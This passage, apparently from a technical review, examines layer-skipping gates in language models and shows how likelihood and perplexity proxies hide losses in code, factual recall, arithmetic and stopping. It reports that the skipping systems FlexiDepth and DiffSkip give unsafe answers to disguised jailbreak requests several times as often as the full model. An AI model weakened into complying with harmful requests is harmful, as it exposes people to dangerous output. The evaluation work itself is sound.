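The second stage used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that tries out decisions, makes those with better rewards more likely and limits the size of each update. Wang froze everything except the gate and the preview network, then trained on 10,000 multiple-choice questions, half from MMLU and half from CMMLU, its Chinese counterpart. For each question the model wrote at most 128 tokens and received

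reward = 0.1 × (share of computation saved) − 0.1 × max(0, Δℓ).

Here Δℓ is the per-token increase in the NLL of the correct option relative to the full-compute model. Wang computes it by teacher forcing on the correct option, but measures computation while the model decodes its own output. The model's output therefore affects the reward only through the computation used to decode it. A wrong answer does not lower the reward as long as the correct option remains as likely as it was under the full-compute model.

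This reward is still a better target than average NLL over ordinary text. It leaves out the filler tokens that could hide a lost date or birthday. Because of the max, the gate also can't make up for damage to one question by improving the likelihood on another. Some dilution remains within each answer, since Δℓ is averaged over the standard answer prefix as well as the option's tokens. If the prefix has three tokens and the option is a single letter, a loss of 1.2 nats on the letter counts as 0.3.

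### What a saving can pay for

Since the two weights are equal, each percentage point of computation saved offsets a Δℓ of 0.01 nats per token. Saving 30% adds 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03 to the reward, and the penalty reaches 0.03 when Δℓ is 0.30. The gate's reward is then zero, the same as for running every layer, and it is positive for any smaller Δℓ.

A rise in loss of 0.30 nats per token multiplies each token's probability by exp(−0.30), or 0.74. A five-token option's probability therefore falls to exp(−1.5), or 22%, of what it was. Wang's weights set μ to 1 in the objective S(g) − μD(g), where S(g) is expressed as a share of full computation and D(g) is measured on the correct options.

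The gate used far less than this allowance. Wang's breakdown of the reward during PPO shows the computation saved rising from 5% to 32% over 2,000 steps, while the penalty never exceeded 0.002. In the last 500 steps, the gate saved two more percentage points of computation, but the larger penalty offset the gain and the total reward stayed at 0.030. The penalties in this breakdown equal 0.1 times the rise in perplexity, which isn't the quantity in the formula, so the breakdown doesn't establish how much likelihood the correct options lost. It does suggest that the loss was small, because a rise of 0.02 at a perplexity of 6.2 is only about 0.003 nats.

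As expected, the gate skipped fewer layers when likelihood had more weight in the reward. With half the weight on likelihood, it skipped 45% of layers instead of 36%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 56.6% to 56.3%. With double the weight, it skipped 28% and scored 56.7%. An engineer can use the weights to make the gate skip more cautiously, but the reward still measures quality only by the likelihood of the correct option.

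The compute saving is also a proxy, because Wang estimates computation by counting executed layers. The gate cut the time per batch by 30% when the model handled one text at a time, but by only 13% when it handled eight at once.

### Why a likely option can still lose

A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly when it gives the right option a higher likelihood than every wrong one, but the reward includes only the right option's likelihood. Suppose the full-compute model gives the right letter a probability of 0.40 and the wrong letters 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15. If the gate changes the wrong letters' probabilities to 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05, the model picks a wrong answer. The right letter's probability is still 0.40, so Δℓ is zero and the gate receives no penalty.

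The answer can also stay correct when the likelihood drops. If the right letter falls to 0.32 and the wrong ones become 0.25, 0.22 and 0.21, the right letter still ranks first, but Δℓ is 0.22 nats. The proxy is safest on questions the model knows well, since a letter with more than half the probability must be the top choice. For a model that gets about 56% of MMLU right, there will be many questions where no letter has that much.

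The gap shows up in real models. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) examined how scores on individual questions change with training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On the ARC Challenge benchmark, the log-likelihood of the right option correlated with compute at above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they divided the right option's probability by the total for all the options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further. They attribute this to the probabilities of particular wrong options, which don't move in a predictable direction as compute increases. They compared models with different amounts of training, so their figures don't measure how often a gate would turn a right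 answer into a wrong one.

The likelihood of the right option can also rise without the model knowing the answer any better. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), showing a model the list of options can make all of them more likely, because the model favours their exact wording, but this doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. A gate could similarly keep the right option's likelihood steady by preserving the model's ability to follow the format while weakening its ability to choose between the options.

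### Lower thresholds hurt code most

Wang lowered the threshold on the finished gate and measured the results. HumanEval-X and MBPP are tests of programming, scored by pass@1.

| Model | Perplexity | MMLU (%) | HumanEval-X (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 6.4 | 55.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| FBS with no gate | 6.25 | 56.4 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| FBS, threshold 0.80 | 6.20 | 56.6 | 46.0 | 46.1 |
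| FBS, threshold 0.70 | 6.25 | 55.9 | 43.6 | 44.0 |

At 0.80, the gated model does slightly better than the ungated one on every measure, so training the gate on likelihood seems to serve the user's interests at that setting. Between 0.80 and 0.70, perplexity rises by less than 1% and MMLU falls by 0.7 points, but HumanEval-X falls by 2.4 points and MBPP by 2.1. Perplexity at 0.70 is the same as without the gate. An engineer who checked only perplexity and MMLU would conclude that the model at 0.70 was still better than the original Qwen model, even though it was slightly worse at HumanEval-X.

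The lower threshold would probably have earned a higher reward. In the code experiment, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 cut computation from 75% to 61% of the full amount, which adds 0.014 to the reward. The rise in perplexity corresponds to 0.008 nats per token. If the log-likelihood of the correct options fell by about as much, the reward would drop by only 0.0008. But a user who values one point on HumanEval-X more than about six percentage points of computation should prefer 0.80.

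These differences are small enough for chance to matter. On a test of 500 problems, a score near 45% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and Wang's table of code results gives no confidence intervals. Running both settings on the same problems removes some of that noise, and scores did fall on both code tests. The perplexity and code figures also may not describe exactly the same behaviour, because at a threshold of 0.80 the gate skipped 30% of layers in the code experiment but 36% in several others.

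It is also unclear how far the likelihood reward caused the loss. The gate skipped 52% of layers because Wang changed its threshold after training, and code might suffer at that rate under any gate. To tell whether the reward or the skip rate was responsible, the paper would need a second gate, trained on correct answers and set to skip just as often, which it doesn't have. The experiment is stronger evidence that perplexity is a poor indicator of damage to code than that training on likelihood causes the damage.

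### Spending computation where it counts

Wang advises against the most aggressive settings for code, JSON, formal mathematics and high-stakes uses, and tests three safeguards at the 0.80 threshold. One always runs the first two layers and the last six. The second makes the gate more cautious at structural tokens such as brackets, colons, quotation marks and line breaks. The third checks the output with a simple validator and, if the output fails, regenerates it at a threshold of 0.90.

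| Setting | Layers skipped (%) | Time (ms) | GSM8K (%) | HumanEval-X (%) | MBPP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 36 | 532 | 39.4 | 46.2 | 46.3 |
| Always run eight layers | 28 | 555 | 39.9 | 46.4 | 46.5 |
| Protect structural tokens | 30 | 560 | 39.5 | 47.0 | 47.1 |
| Validate and retry | 36 | 540 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 46.9 |

Protecting eight layers and protecting structural tokens take about the same time, but protecting structural tokens adds 0.8 points on each code test, compared with 0.2 for protecting eight layers. On GSM8K's maths problems, protecting eight layers helps more, adding 0.5 points compared with 0.1. If these small differences are real, the gate had been giving structural tokens too little computation for code. That would fit the earlier finding that punctuation skips unusually many layers. Brackets and commas are often easy to predict, so a gate trained on likelihood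 gets little reward for running more layers on them.

Validating and retrying probably adds more than the reported 8 ms, the figure that makes its gain of 0.6 points on each code test seem the best trade-off. Wang gives a retry rate of about 8% as representative, and generation at a threshold of 0.90 took 688 ms in the code experiment, so full retries would add about 55 ms on average. The method also works only where a program can recognise a bad output, so it can catch broken JSON but not a wrong date.

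### What reinforcement learning added

Wang also tested a gate trained with only the first stage. It skipped 34.2% of layers, took 551 ms and scored 56.3% on MMLU. The gate also trained with PPO skipped 36.0%, took 532 ms and scored 56.6%. Perplexity was 6.2 for both. Most of the speed-up therefore came from the first stage. Wang concludes that PPO calibrates the skip decisions better, especially at aggressive thresholds, but this comparison covers only one setting for each gate and includes no code results.

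Wang already had the answer key to all 10,000 questions, so an outcome reward for choosing the right option would have needed no new data. Instead, the second stage still used likelihood as a proxy for quality and only narrowed the text it was measured on.

The 0.3-point gain on MMLU is weak evidence that the gate improved in general, because the training questions came from the same two benchmarks on which Wang reports gains and had the same format as the tests. Wang says they came from the development sets and that a search found no exact overlap with the evaluation questions. But the official MMLU development set is too small to supply the 5,000 questions that Wang used. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, lists five development questions for each of 57 subjects, or 285 in total, and 1,540 validation questions. Together these make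 1,825, and Wang doesn't explain where the other 3,175 came from.

### Factuality, structure and reasoning

Wang measured factuality only in a limited way. For each of 200 prompts, the model read a short paragraph of evidence and wrote two to four sentences based on it. A second language model split each output into claims and checked them against the paragraph. The share of supported claims was 0.74 for the original model and 0.78 for the complete FBS. This is mildly reassuring about the default setting, although the Chunk-Head or the preview could have made up for harm done by the gate. Wang didn't repeat the test at different thresholds. Since the facts were in the prompt, the test also doesn't show whether the model could still recall a birthday or a drug dose from memory, where skipped layers might do more harm.

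For reasoning, Wang reports only the accuracy of final answers. On GSM8K, the original model solved 37.0% of the problems, FBS without the gate solved 38.8% and the complete system solved 39.4%. But Wang warns in the limitations section that skipping middle layers can make intermediate steps less reliable even when the final answer is right. The gate skips mostly middle layers, roughly from layer 10 to layer 20, and nobody graded the reasoning steps the model produced with those layers skipped.

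The evidence on structure comes from pass@1 on the two code tests, which doesn't separate structural errors from logical ones. Counting parser errors at each threshold would have shown how much of the drop at 0.70 came from invalid structure. Wang names invalid JSON as a reason to retry an output, but reports no test of how often the gate produces it.

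## Layer-skipping gates that pass likelihood tests and fail at writing answers

Wang found that the Skip-Gate lowered scores on code by two or three points, a drop that perplexity didn't reflect. Laitenberger and colleagues found far larger gaps when they compared several layer-skipping methods on a small Llama model, scoring each by the likelihood it gave to the options in multiple-choice questions and by the answers it wrote. One version of Mixture-of-Depths beat the original model on the likelihood tests but wrote no correct answers. Their own method, GateSkip, did much better at writing answers, even though its gates also learn from likelihood.

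### Mixture-of-Depths

Mixture-of-Depths fixes the amount of computation in advance and lets the model choose which tokens receive it. In *Mixture-of-Depths* (2024), Raposo, Ritter and colleagues gave each gated layer a router, a list of learned weights w that turns a token's hidden state x into a score, r = w · x. The layer processes only the k tokens with the highest scores. Their new state is

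x + r f(x),

where f stands for the layer's attention and feed-forward parts, and all other tokens keep x unchanged. Multiplying by r allows the router to learn by gradient descent. If a stronger correction to some token would lower the loss, training raises that token's score, which also makes the layer more likely to process it. The loss needs no penalty for computation, because k already limits it.

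Later tokens can't attend to a token in a layer it skipped, so each routing decision affects future predictions as well as the current one. Raposo and colleagues note that only the language-modelling loss guides the trade-off between them.

Their best models gated every second layer, and each gated layer processed one token in eight. Models that picked the tokens at random did much worse, so the router had learned something about which tokens need computation. With the same training computation, the best models improved the final log-probability by up to 1.5% over an ordinary transformer. Others matched the ordinary model's loss and ran more than 50% faster per step.

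Ranking tokens is a problem when the model writes, because a token's rank depends on later tokens that don't exist yet. Raposo and colleagues solved this with a small network that predicts whether a token will be among the top k. Its predictions were soon right at least 97% of the time, and switching to it barely changed the loss on 256,000 held-out sequences. That test covered the effect of routing without later tokens, but not the effect of the model's own mistakes, because the model was given the text instead of writing it. Raposo and colleagues didn't test written answers.

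### GateSkip

GateSkip puts its gate at the end of each attention and feed-forward part, where it scales the correction before the model adds it to the hidden state:

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + o(ℓ) × g(ℓ), with g(ℓ) = σ(W h(ℓ) + b).

Here g(ℓ) has one number between 0 and 1 for each entry of the hidden state, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The bias b starts at 5, and σ(5) is 0.993, so the gated model starts out nearly identical to the original. The loss is cross-entropy plus 0.1 times the average size of the gate values.

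Laitenberger and colleagues decide which tokens skip a layer by averaging each token's gate values into one score and setting the threshold at a quantile of that layer's scores. For example, if five tokens score 0.684, 0.688, 0.691, 0.701 and 0.703, and the layer may process 80% of them, the threshold is 0.687 and only the first token skips. The scores come from the current batch, so whether a token skips can depend on the other texts in the batch.

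In one attention layer, the gate scores clustered between 0.68 and 0.695 for tokens to skip and at about 0.702 for tokens to keep. Other layers had similar clusters shifted by a few thousandths, so a single threshold for the whole model would have made some layers skip everything. This makes the scores useful only for ranking tokens. When a token with a score of 0.69 skips a layer, it loses a correction that the gate would otherwise have applied at about 69% of its strength.

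Whether small gates can recognise important tokens is disputed. In *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers*, Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024) trained simple skip gates on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, using KL divergence plus a penalty for each layer. Some gates received the token's hidden state, and others received the same vector of ones for every token. Both kinds did equally well, so the hidden state hadn't helped the gates choose between tokens. A gate like that could lose the date in the earlier example. GateSkip's gates seem better at telling tokens apart. They gave punctuation high values, whereas the Skip-Gate often skipped it, and in some attention layers they gave numbers higher values than other kinds of token.

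### Two scores for each method

Laitenberger and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters. The likelihood score is an average over six multiple-choice benchmarks. The written score is an average over GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. On both, the model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer. The rival methods included LayerSkip (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, *LayerSkip*, 2024), which trains a model to exit early, and a "router-tuned" Mixture-of-Depths, which trains only the routers and keeps the original model frozen. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

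| Method | Likelihood, 0% saved | Written, 0% saved | Likelihood, 15% saved | Written, 15% saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.1 | 31.0 | – | – |
| Random skipping | – | – | 25.6 | 1.7 |
| Router-tuned Mixture-of-Depths | 51.3 | 0.0 | 23.7 | 0.0 |
| Mixture-of-Depths | 44.2 | 20.8 | 31.9 | 4.0 |
| LayerSkip | 38.3 | 10.7 | 38.3 | 10.7 |
| GateSkip | 47.4 | 23.5 | 38.9 | 22.1 |

With 15% of the computation saved, Mixture-of-Depths kept 72% of its full-compute score on likelihood tests but only 19% of its score on written answers. LayerSkip and GateSkip were almost level on the likelihood tests, yet GateSkip wrote twice as many correct answers. LayerSkip's scores are the same at every level of saving, so its row doesn't show how much skipping more would lower them. CALM, an early-exit method included as a baseline, scored 30.7 on likelihood and about 3 on written answers.

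GateSkip kept 94% of the written score it achieved at full compute, which fits the paper's claim of retaining more than 90% of baseline accuracy. But it kept only 71% of the original model's score, because adding the gates had already lowered the score by seven points before any token skipped a layer. The compute saving is a theoretical count, and on an optimised server, skipping 15% of tokens instead of 5% reduced the running time by only 0.2%.

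### Why the gap is hard to interpret

Skipping can't have caused the zero for router-tuned Mixture-of-Depths in the table, because the model saved no computation. Laitenberger and colleagues don't explain the result. Perhaps the model, being frozen, couldn't learn the answer format that the other models learned during fine-tuning.

The two scores in each row also come from differently trained copies of the model. Laitenberger and colleagues fine-tuned one copy for the written tests on worked solutions to the training questions of the same two benchmarks, and another for the likelihood tests on ordinary web pages for an hour. Fine-tuning alone can change scores considerably. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without skipping any layers, its accuracy rose from 67.6% to 77.5% on ARC Challenge and fell from 83.8% to 79.8% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

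GateSkip's results on larger models suggest that the training data mattered a great deal. On Llama-3.1-8B with 15% of compute saved, accuracy on written answers fell only from 57.3% to 55.0%, while likelihood-scored accuracy fell from 62.8% to 44.2%. The likelihood tests overstated the damage to written answers in this case, so they don't always make a gate look better than it is. The result also shows that a model can still write accurate answers after its gates are trained on likelihood.

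Several of the likelihood scores are also close to chance, so they hardly count as passes. CommonsenseQA appears in both sets of tests, and guessing would score 20%. With 15% saved, Mixture-of-Depths scored 20.9% by likelihood and 6.1% on written answers, LayerSkip 19.0% and 16.4%, and GateSkip 36.2% and 35.3%. The likelihood scores on these questions already showed that Mixture-of-Depths and LayerSkip were failing, but this was not clear from the average because scores on easier benchmarks raised it. LayerSkip, for instance, scored 72% on PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. Mixture-of-Depths' written score of 6.1% is well below chance, so many of its answers probably named none of the options.

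Mixture-of-Depths was also at a disadvantage, and may have collapsed because it had too little training. Raposo and colleagues trained their models from scratch, while Laitenberger and colleagues added routers to an already trained model and fine-tuned it briefly.

The clearest evidence that likelihood tests can miss damage comes from variants of GateSkip, which had the same training data within each set of tests. Moving the gate from the end of each part to its entrance reduced written accuracy from 23.2% to 1.0% with 15% of compute saved, but reduced the likelihood score only from 37.8% to 35.7%. Freezing the original model's weights cut written accuracy to 12.7% and left the likelihood score at 37.5%. All the variants were trained with the same cross-entropy loss, so the loss alone doesn't explain which ones failed. Most of the difference came from the gate's design and the model's freedom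 to adapt to skipping.

### Tasks the gates had not seen

Laitenberger and colleagues also had the GateSkip model write answers to questions from MMLU and PIQA, which weren't in its fine-tuning data. On MMLU, the original model scored 22.8%. GateSkip scored 14.0% with no compute saved, 18.6% with 15% saved and 5.1% with 45% saved. On PIQA, the original scored 22.9%, and GateSkip rose from 14.3% with no compute saved to 29.8% with 25% saved. Random skipping scored 2% or less at those savings.

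Guessing would score about 50% on PIQA, which has two options per question, and about 25% on MMLU, which has four. All these models score below that, so the results probably depend more on whether the model wrote a readable answer than on what it knew. This casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that allocating computation well can improve quality on some unfamiliar tasks. The tests covered only GateSkip and random skipping, so how the other methods would have scored is unknown.

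LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, gives a cleaner comparison between perplexity and accuracy.

| Model | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 89.8 | 31.0 |
| GateSkip, 0% saved | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| GateSkip, 10% saved | 70.9 | 28.4 |
| GateSkip, 20% saved | 588 | 15.8 |
| GateSkip, 30% saved | 9,180 | 4.6 |

When GateSkip saved 10% of compute, it had better perplexity than the original model but predicted fewer words correctly, so perplexity was misleading about this small loss. At savings of 20% or more, perplexity rose steeply enough to make the larger loss obvious.

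### How early exits corrupt the text

Glavas and colleagues describe two ways in which errors compound when a model writes with fewer layers. The model continues from tokens it got wrong, and later tokens use approximations of the missing keys and values. In *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026), Kaplan isolated the first effect. He attached a readout, a small trained matrix that allows the model to predict a token from an intermediate layer, to layer 12 of a 24-layer Qwen model and had the model write every token from that layer. The upper layers never ran during writing, so their missing keys and values couldn't cause errors.

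Kaplan trained the readout by cross-entropy to reproduce the full-compute model's tokens on text that the full-compute model wrote. On such text, roughly seven in ten of the readout's tokens were acceptable, meaning they were among the likeliest tokens that together make up 90% of the full-compute model's probability. When the readout continued its own text, the text broke down after about eight tokens. Under the full-compute model, this text had a perplexity of 178, compared with 1.70 for text that the full-compute model wrote itself.

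Kaplan suspected that the readout was failing because it had never been fitted on degenerate text. He refitted it on 2,494 positions from its own degenerate output, labelled with the tokens the full-compute model would have produced there. Perplexity fell by a factor of eleven, to 16.0, but the text still broke down after about nine tokens.

With the refitted readout, the average NLL fell from 5.18 nats per token to 2.77, about halfway back to the full-compute model's 0.53. The text stayed coherent for only one more token, so nearly all of the improvement must have come after it became incoherent, as the nonsense grew less improbable. A model can even lower its perplexity by repeating itself, since repetition is easy to predict, and repetition loops also occur in the layer-skipping systems FlexiDepth and DiffSkip. Low perplexity on generated text is therefore weak evidence that a repair has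 worked.

Kaplan's measure of coherence is also based on likelihood, because it counts the tokens before the text crosses a fixed likelihood bound. This measure was more informative than perplexity because it recorded when the text failed instead of averaging over the whole text. Kaplan concludes that the failure is structural and would persist even if the training data matched the text in use. That may be right, but one refit on 2,494 positions is a limited test. The refitted readout makes new mistakes, and training on those too might have helped.

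Running all the layers for some tokens helps much more, especially if those tokens are well chosen. With half the full compute, perplexity was 14.4 when the whole network ran at regular intervals and 3.2 when it ran whenever the readout's confidence was low.

### Wrong sums in fluent text

Even with such a confidence rule, accuracy can fall sharply. Kaplan gave 60 arithmetic word problems to three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and each solved all 60 when every layer ran. With early exit at half depth and a confidence threshold of 0.7, they solved 10, 12 and 28. One gated model was asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons. It began with a plausible explanation of how to divide, then wrote "Miles: 1000", a number that wasn't in the question.

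Judged token by token, arithmetic had looked like the safest of the seven kinds of text Kaplan tested. About 87% of the readout's tokens were acceptable, because the wording around the numbers is predictable. Perplexity was more informative, ranking the two thresholds correctly within each model, but it was less reliable between models. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, raising the threshold to 0.85 lowered perplexity from 3.55 to 2.53 and raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 34. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model also improved on both measures. But Llama at the lower threshold had better perplexity than Qwen at the higher one (2.07 against 2.53) and solved slightly fewer problems (28 against 34).

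The scoring may overstate the loss somewhat. Kaplan counted an answer as correct only if the right number was among the last three in the text, so a model that solved the problem and then wrote three or more other numbers would have failed.

Another possible explanation for wrong sums, besides compounding, is that removing layers damages the ability to calculate, as Shrestha and colleagues argue. One of their pruned models was asked how many eggs 32 chickens lay in a week if each lays six a day. It wrote 32 × 6 = 364 instead of 192, and then 364 × 7 = 2,448 instead of 2,548. The first error guaranteed a wrong answer, but it doesn't explain the second error.

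Their measurements support this. On sums with one-token answers, where no earlier mistake can interfere, removing a quarter of the layers reduced average accuracy from 72.5% to 29%. Retraining on the original models' answers raised it to only 51.1%. Some of the single-layer removals that hurt mathematics most also left text quality largely intact. In the most favourable test, they retrained all the weights of a pruned Llama model on the original model's solutions to GSM8K training problems. Its accuracy on the test problems rose from 0.9% to 51.5%, still far below the original 79.3%. However, these experiments removed the layers for every token, whereas a gate can run a layer for the tokens that need it, if it identifies them correctly.

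### Recalling facts at half depth

Elhoushi and colleagues earlier found that factual recall suffers in a similar way. They made Llama 2 7B exit after layer 16 of 32 for every token, with no gate. They then trained the model on 52 billion tokens of text to cope with this. During training, later layers dropped out at random more often than earlier ones, and the loss included the cross-entropy of predictions from intermediate layers.

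| Test | All 32 layers | Exit at layer 16 | Exit at layer 16, after LayerSkip training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia perplexity | 4.32 | 1,900 | 8.12 |
| MMLU (%) | 46.0 | 38.9 | 40.2 |
| Natural Questions (%) | 25.1 | 0.06 | 4.07 |
| TriviaQA (%) | 58.5 | 0.6 | 11.8 |

On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the model must supply facts without answer options. Training removed about 90% of the rise in NLL on Wikipedia text, but restored only 16% of the lost accuracy on Natural Questions and 19% on TriviaQA. A perplexity of 8.12 is still nearly double the original, so an engineer would notice that the model was worse, but would probably not guess that it had lost more than four-fifths of its correct answers on Natural Questions.

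MMLU scores fell much less, even before the training. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice answer is a single token, so errors can't compound, and because the model has to choose between only four options instead of thousands of possible tokens. The second reason seems more important for factual questions, whose answers are usually only a few words long. A model with only partial information about the answer may be able to pick it from a list and still be unable to produce it.

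Likelihood training worked far better when the training text closely matched the task. Elhoushi and colleagues fine-tuned a 24-layer model to turn spoken-style requests into structured JSON, and counted only exact matches as correct. Removing layers reduced the model's score to zero unless it had been trained with LayerSkip. LayerSkip training let it score 77% when it exited at layer 12, but lowered its score by three points when all the layers ran.

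## FlexiDepth, DiffSkip and SafeDepth: lost safety and a repair by direct supervision

Skipping layers can also weaken the effect of safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Li and Harris tested two layer-skipping systems, FlexiDepth and DiffSkip, built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Both gave unsafe answers several times as often as the original model, even though some of their scores on standard tests were higher. Li and Harris then built SafeDepth, whose gate learns partly from whether finished answers are safe.

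### Routers on a frozen model

FlexiDepth (Luo, Wang and Yan, *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*, 2025) adds a router and an adapter to each of the last 16 of Llama's 32 layers and leaves the original weights frozen. The router gives each token a score g between 0 and 1. If g is above a threshold, the token goes through the layer, and FlexiDepth multiplies the output of the feed-forward part by g so that the gradient can reach the router. Otherwise the token skips attention and goes through the adapter, a feed-forward network with a sixteenth of the usual inner width. FlexiDepth multiplies the adapter's output by 1 − g. The layer computes keys and values for every token, including those that skip it.

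For each token, the routers and adapters learn from

loss = NLL + 0.001 × (sum of the token's scores over the gated layers)².

A token whose 16 scores add up to 8 incurs a penalty of 0.064 nats, and one whose scores add up to 12 incurs 0.144. The training texts came from Tulu-v2, a set of 326,000 instruction-following conversations. No term in the loss measures whether an answer is safe, true or valid.

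Without its adapters, FlexiDepth kept only 28% of the original model's average score. A "skip" in FlexiDepth therefore replaces a layer with a much smaller one trained on Tulu-v2, which makes it harder to tell what causes a change in behaviour.

DiffSkip (Luo, Wang and Yan, 2025) always runs attention and skips only feed-forward parts. Its router takes as input how much attention has just changed the token's state, because that change resembles the one the feed-forward part would make. DiffSkip also divides each token's computation penalty by the perplexity of the next token, which is the same as multiplying it by the probability the model gives that token. If the next token has a probability of 0.9, the pressure to skip is nine times as strong as when it has a probability of 0.1. Likelihood therefore enters the loss twice, as the measure of quality and as the weight on the computation penalty.

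In their own tests, Luo and colleagues found that FlexiDepth reached 100.7% of the original model's average score with eight layers skipped. DiffSkip, with eight feed-forward parts skipped, kept 96.6% of the original score on tests with one-token answers and 86.0% on tests with longer ones. FlexiDepth showed a similar gap when they doubled its computation penalty. Its score fell from 32.3% to 14.0% on HumanEval, but only from 74.3% to 72.1% on HellaSwag, which compares the likelihoods of several endings to a description of an everyday scene to see whether the model prefers the best one.

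### Unsafe answers and false beliefs

Li and Harris compared both systems with the full model. The table gives percentages.

| Test | Full model | FlexiDepth | DiffSkip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, WildJailbreak | 8.3 | 41.7 | 31.3 |
| Unsafe answers, HarmBench-HJ | 9.0 | 55.4 | 45.6 |
| Unsafe answers, StrongREJECT | 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| False refusals, XSTest | 4.4 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 53.4 | 48.5 | 45.4 |
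| HellaSwag | 69.3 | 73.0 | 72.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 31.1 | 29.3 | 12.2 |

The harmful requests in WildJailbreak and HarmBench-HJ are disguised, for instance as fiction or role-play, while those in StrongREJECT are more open. XSTest contains harmless questions that sound dangerous. A second language model, WildGuard, judged whether each answer was unsafe or a refusal.

FlexiDepth and DiffSkip still refused nearly all the openly harmful requests and failed mainly on the disguised ones. FlexiDepth refused 5.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts and DiffSkip 7.8%, compared with 21.9% for the full model. But both refused more harmless XSTest questions than the full model did, so they had become worse at telling which requests to refuse, rather than simply more compliant.

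The WildJailbreak figures correspond to 8, 40 and 30 unsafe answers out of only 96. The HarmBench-HJ figures are consistent with a sample of 1,600 prompts and show an even larger difference, so chance is unlikely to explain the results.

HellaSwag and TruthfulQA scores moved in opposite directions, even though Li and Harris scored both by likelihood. The best ending to an everyday scene is usually likely text, so HellaSwag measures much the same ability as the training loss. On TruthfulQA, however, the likely answer is often a popular misconception.

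Refusals, like the date in the earlier example, can depend on a few tokens that have little effect on the average loss. Li and Harris cite research showing that safety training can act mainly on the first few tokens of an answer. Training on ordinary conversations also does little to train the gate to preserve computation that matters mostly for disguised harmful requests.

### Answers that never end

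DiffSkip's training loss also didn't prevent it from repeating itself. Li and Harris let the models write up to 1,024 tokens in reply to each WildJailbreak prompt, and DiffSkip got stuck repeating the same text in 92% of its answers. Its answers averaged 1,022 tokens, compared with 123 for the full model. Although DiffSkip skipped computation at each token, it used 3.5 times as much in total as the full model.

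On GSM8K, with a limit of 512 tokens, DiffSkip looped in 95% of its answers and used 1.8 times the full model's computation. It still got 63% of the problems right. Since only 5% of its answers didn't loop, at least 58% were correct but looped, so DiffSkip usually solved the problem and then failed to stop.

The end of an answer is a single token, so a model can become much worse at stopping with little effect on its average NLL. Under teacher forcing, the text also ends where the training answer ends, whatever the model would have written next. The speed test in the DiffSkip paper couldn't have revealed the loops either, because Luo and colleagues fixed the output at five tokens on tasks with longer answers.

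A model can loop without a learned gate. After the pruning method ShortGPT removed eight layers, the model looped in 98% of its WildJailbreak answers. The missing computation may therefore have been enough to cause DiffSkip's loops, regardless of the signal used to train its router.

FlexiDepth looped far less often, in 4% of its WildJailbreak answers and 2.7% of its GSM8K answers. It still used 1.8 times the full model's computation on WildJailbreak, because its answers averaged 358 tokens. Even if every loop ran to the limit, loops would account for only 43 of those tokens. Most of the extra length probably came from complying with requests that the full model refused in a sentence or two.

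Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki (2026) later confirmed in *vSkipper* that FlexiDepth sometimes repeats itself. On 500 GSM8K prompts, the released model repeated its answer line endlessly 2.2% of the time, while the original model never did. Even rare loops can add many tokens. In a test with 3,600 requests, 99 of FlexiDepth's answers filled the available space, thousands of tokens each, compared with three of the original model's. FlexiDepth averaged 330 tokens per request, compared with 116 for the original.

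Da and colleagues also found that FlexiDepth wrote more slowly than the original model in a standard program, by 21% for one request at a time and 15% for eight. Luo and colleagues had already reported no real speed-up, since tokens in the same batch need different layers. Da and colleagues then wrote software that groups tokens by the router's decisions. When they forced both models to write answers of the same length under heavy load, FlexiDepth's average response time on GSM8K was 37% shorter. When each model stopped by itself, FlexiDepth took 38 seconds and the original 22, because FlexiDepth's loops added more time than it saved per token.

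The same tests qualify the claim that FlexiDepth preserves performance. Accuracy fell by 8.4 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks that FlexiDepth's original evaluation didn't include.

*AVERT* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that FlexiDepth repeated itself even when it skipped few layers. The paper tested it as a baseline on Llama-3.1-8B, with a tenth of the usual computation penalty. FlexiDepth ran 89% of the layers and took 1.9% longer per token than the same model with every layer forced to run. When asked how to wrap a present, it repeated the steps for cutting and taping the paper. A language model that graded answers from 1 to 5 gave it 2.5 on average, against 3.7 for a separately fine-tuned model without gates. Word overlap with the reference answers fell only from 0.28 to 0.26, but repeating relevant words lowers that score little.

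### Missing layers or new training?

FlexiDepth and DiffSkip not only skip layers but also add adapters, which were trained to make Tulu-v2 answers more likely. That objective did not reward preserving the refusals that Meta had trained into Llama, so the adapters themselves could have caused some of the unsafe answers.

Luo and colleagues considered whether training data could explain why FlexiDepth sometimes beat the original model. A Llama-3 model fully fine-tuned on Tulu-v2 scored 55% on GSM8K, while FlexiDepth scored 70% with four layers skipped, so they concluded that the data alone didn't explain the gains. Neither they nor Li and Harris report how often that fine-tuned model gave unsafe answers, which would have helped to show how much training on the data reduces safety without any skipping.

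Li and Harris instead forced FlexiDepth to run the layers it would have skipped. They did this while the model processed the prompt, while it wrote the answer, or throughout. The results are again percentages.

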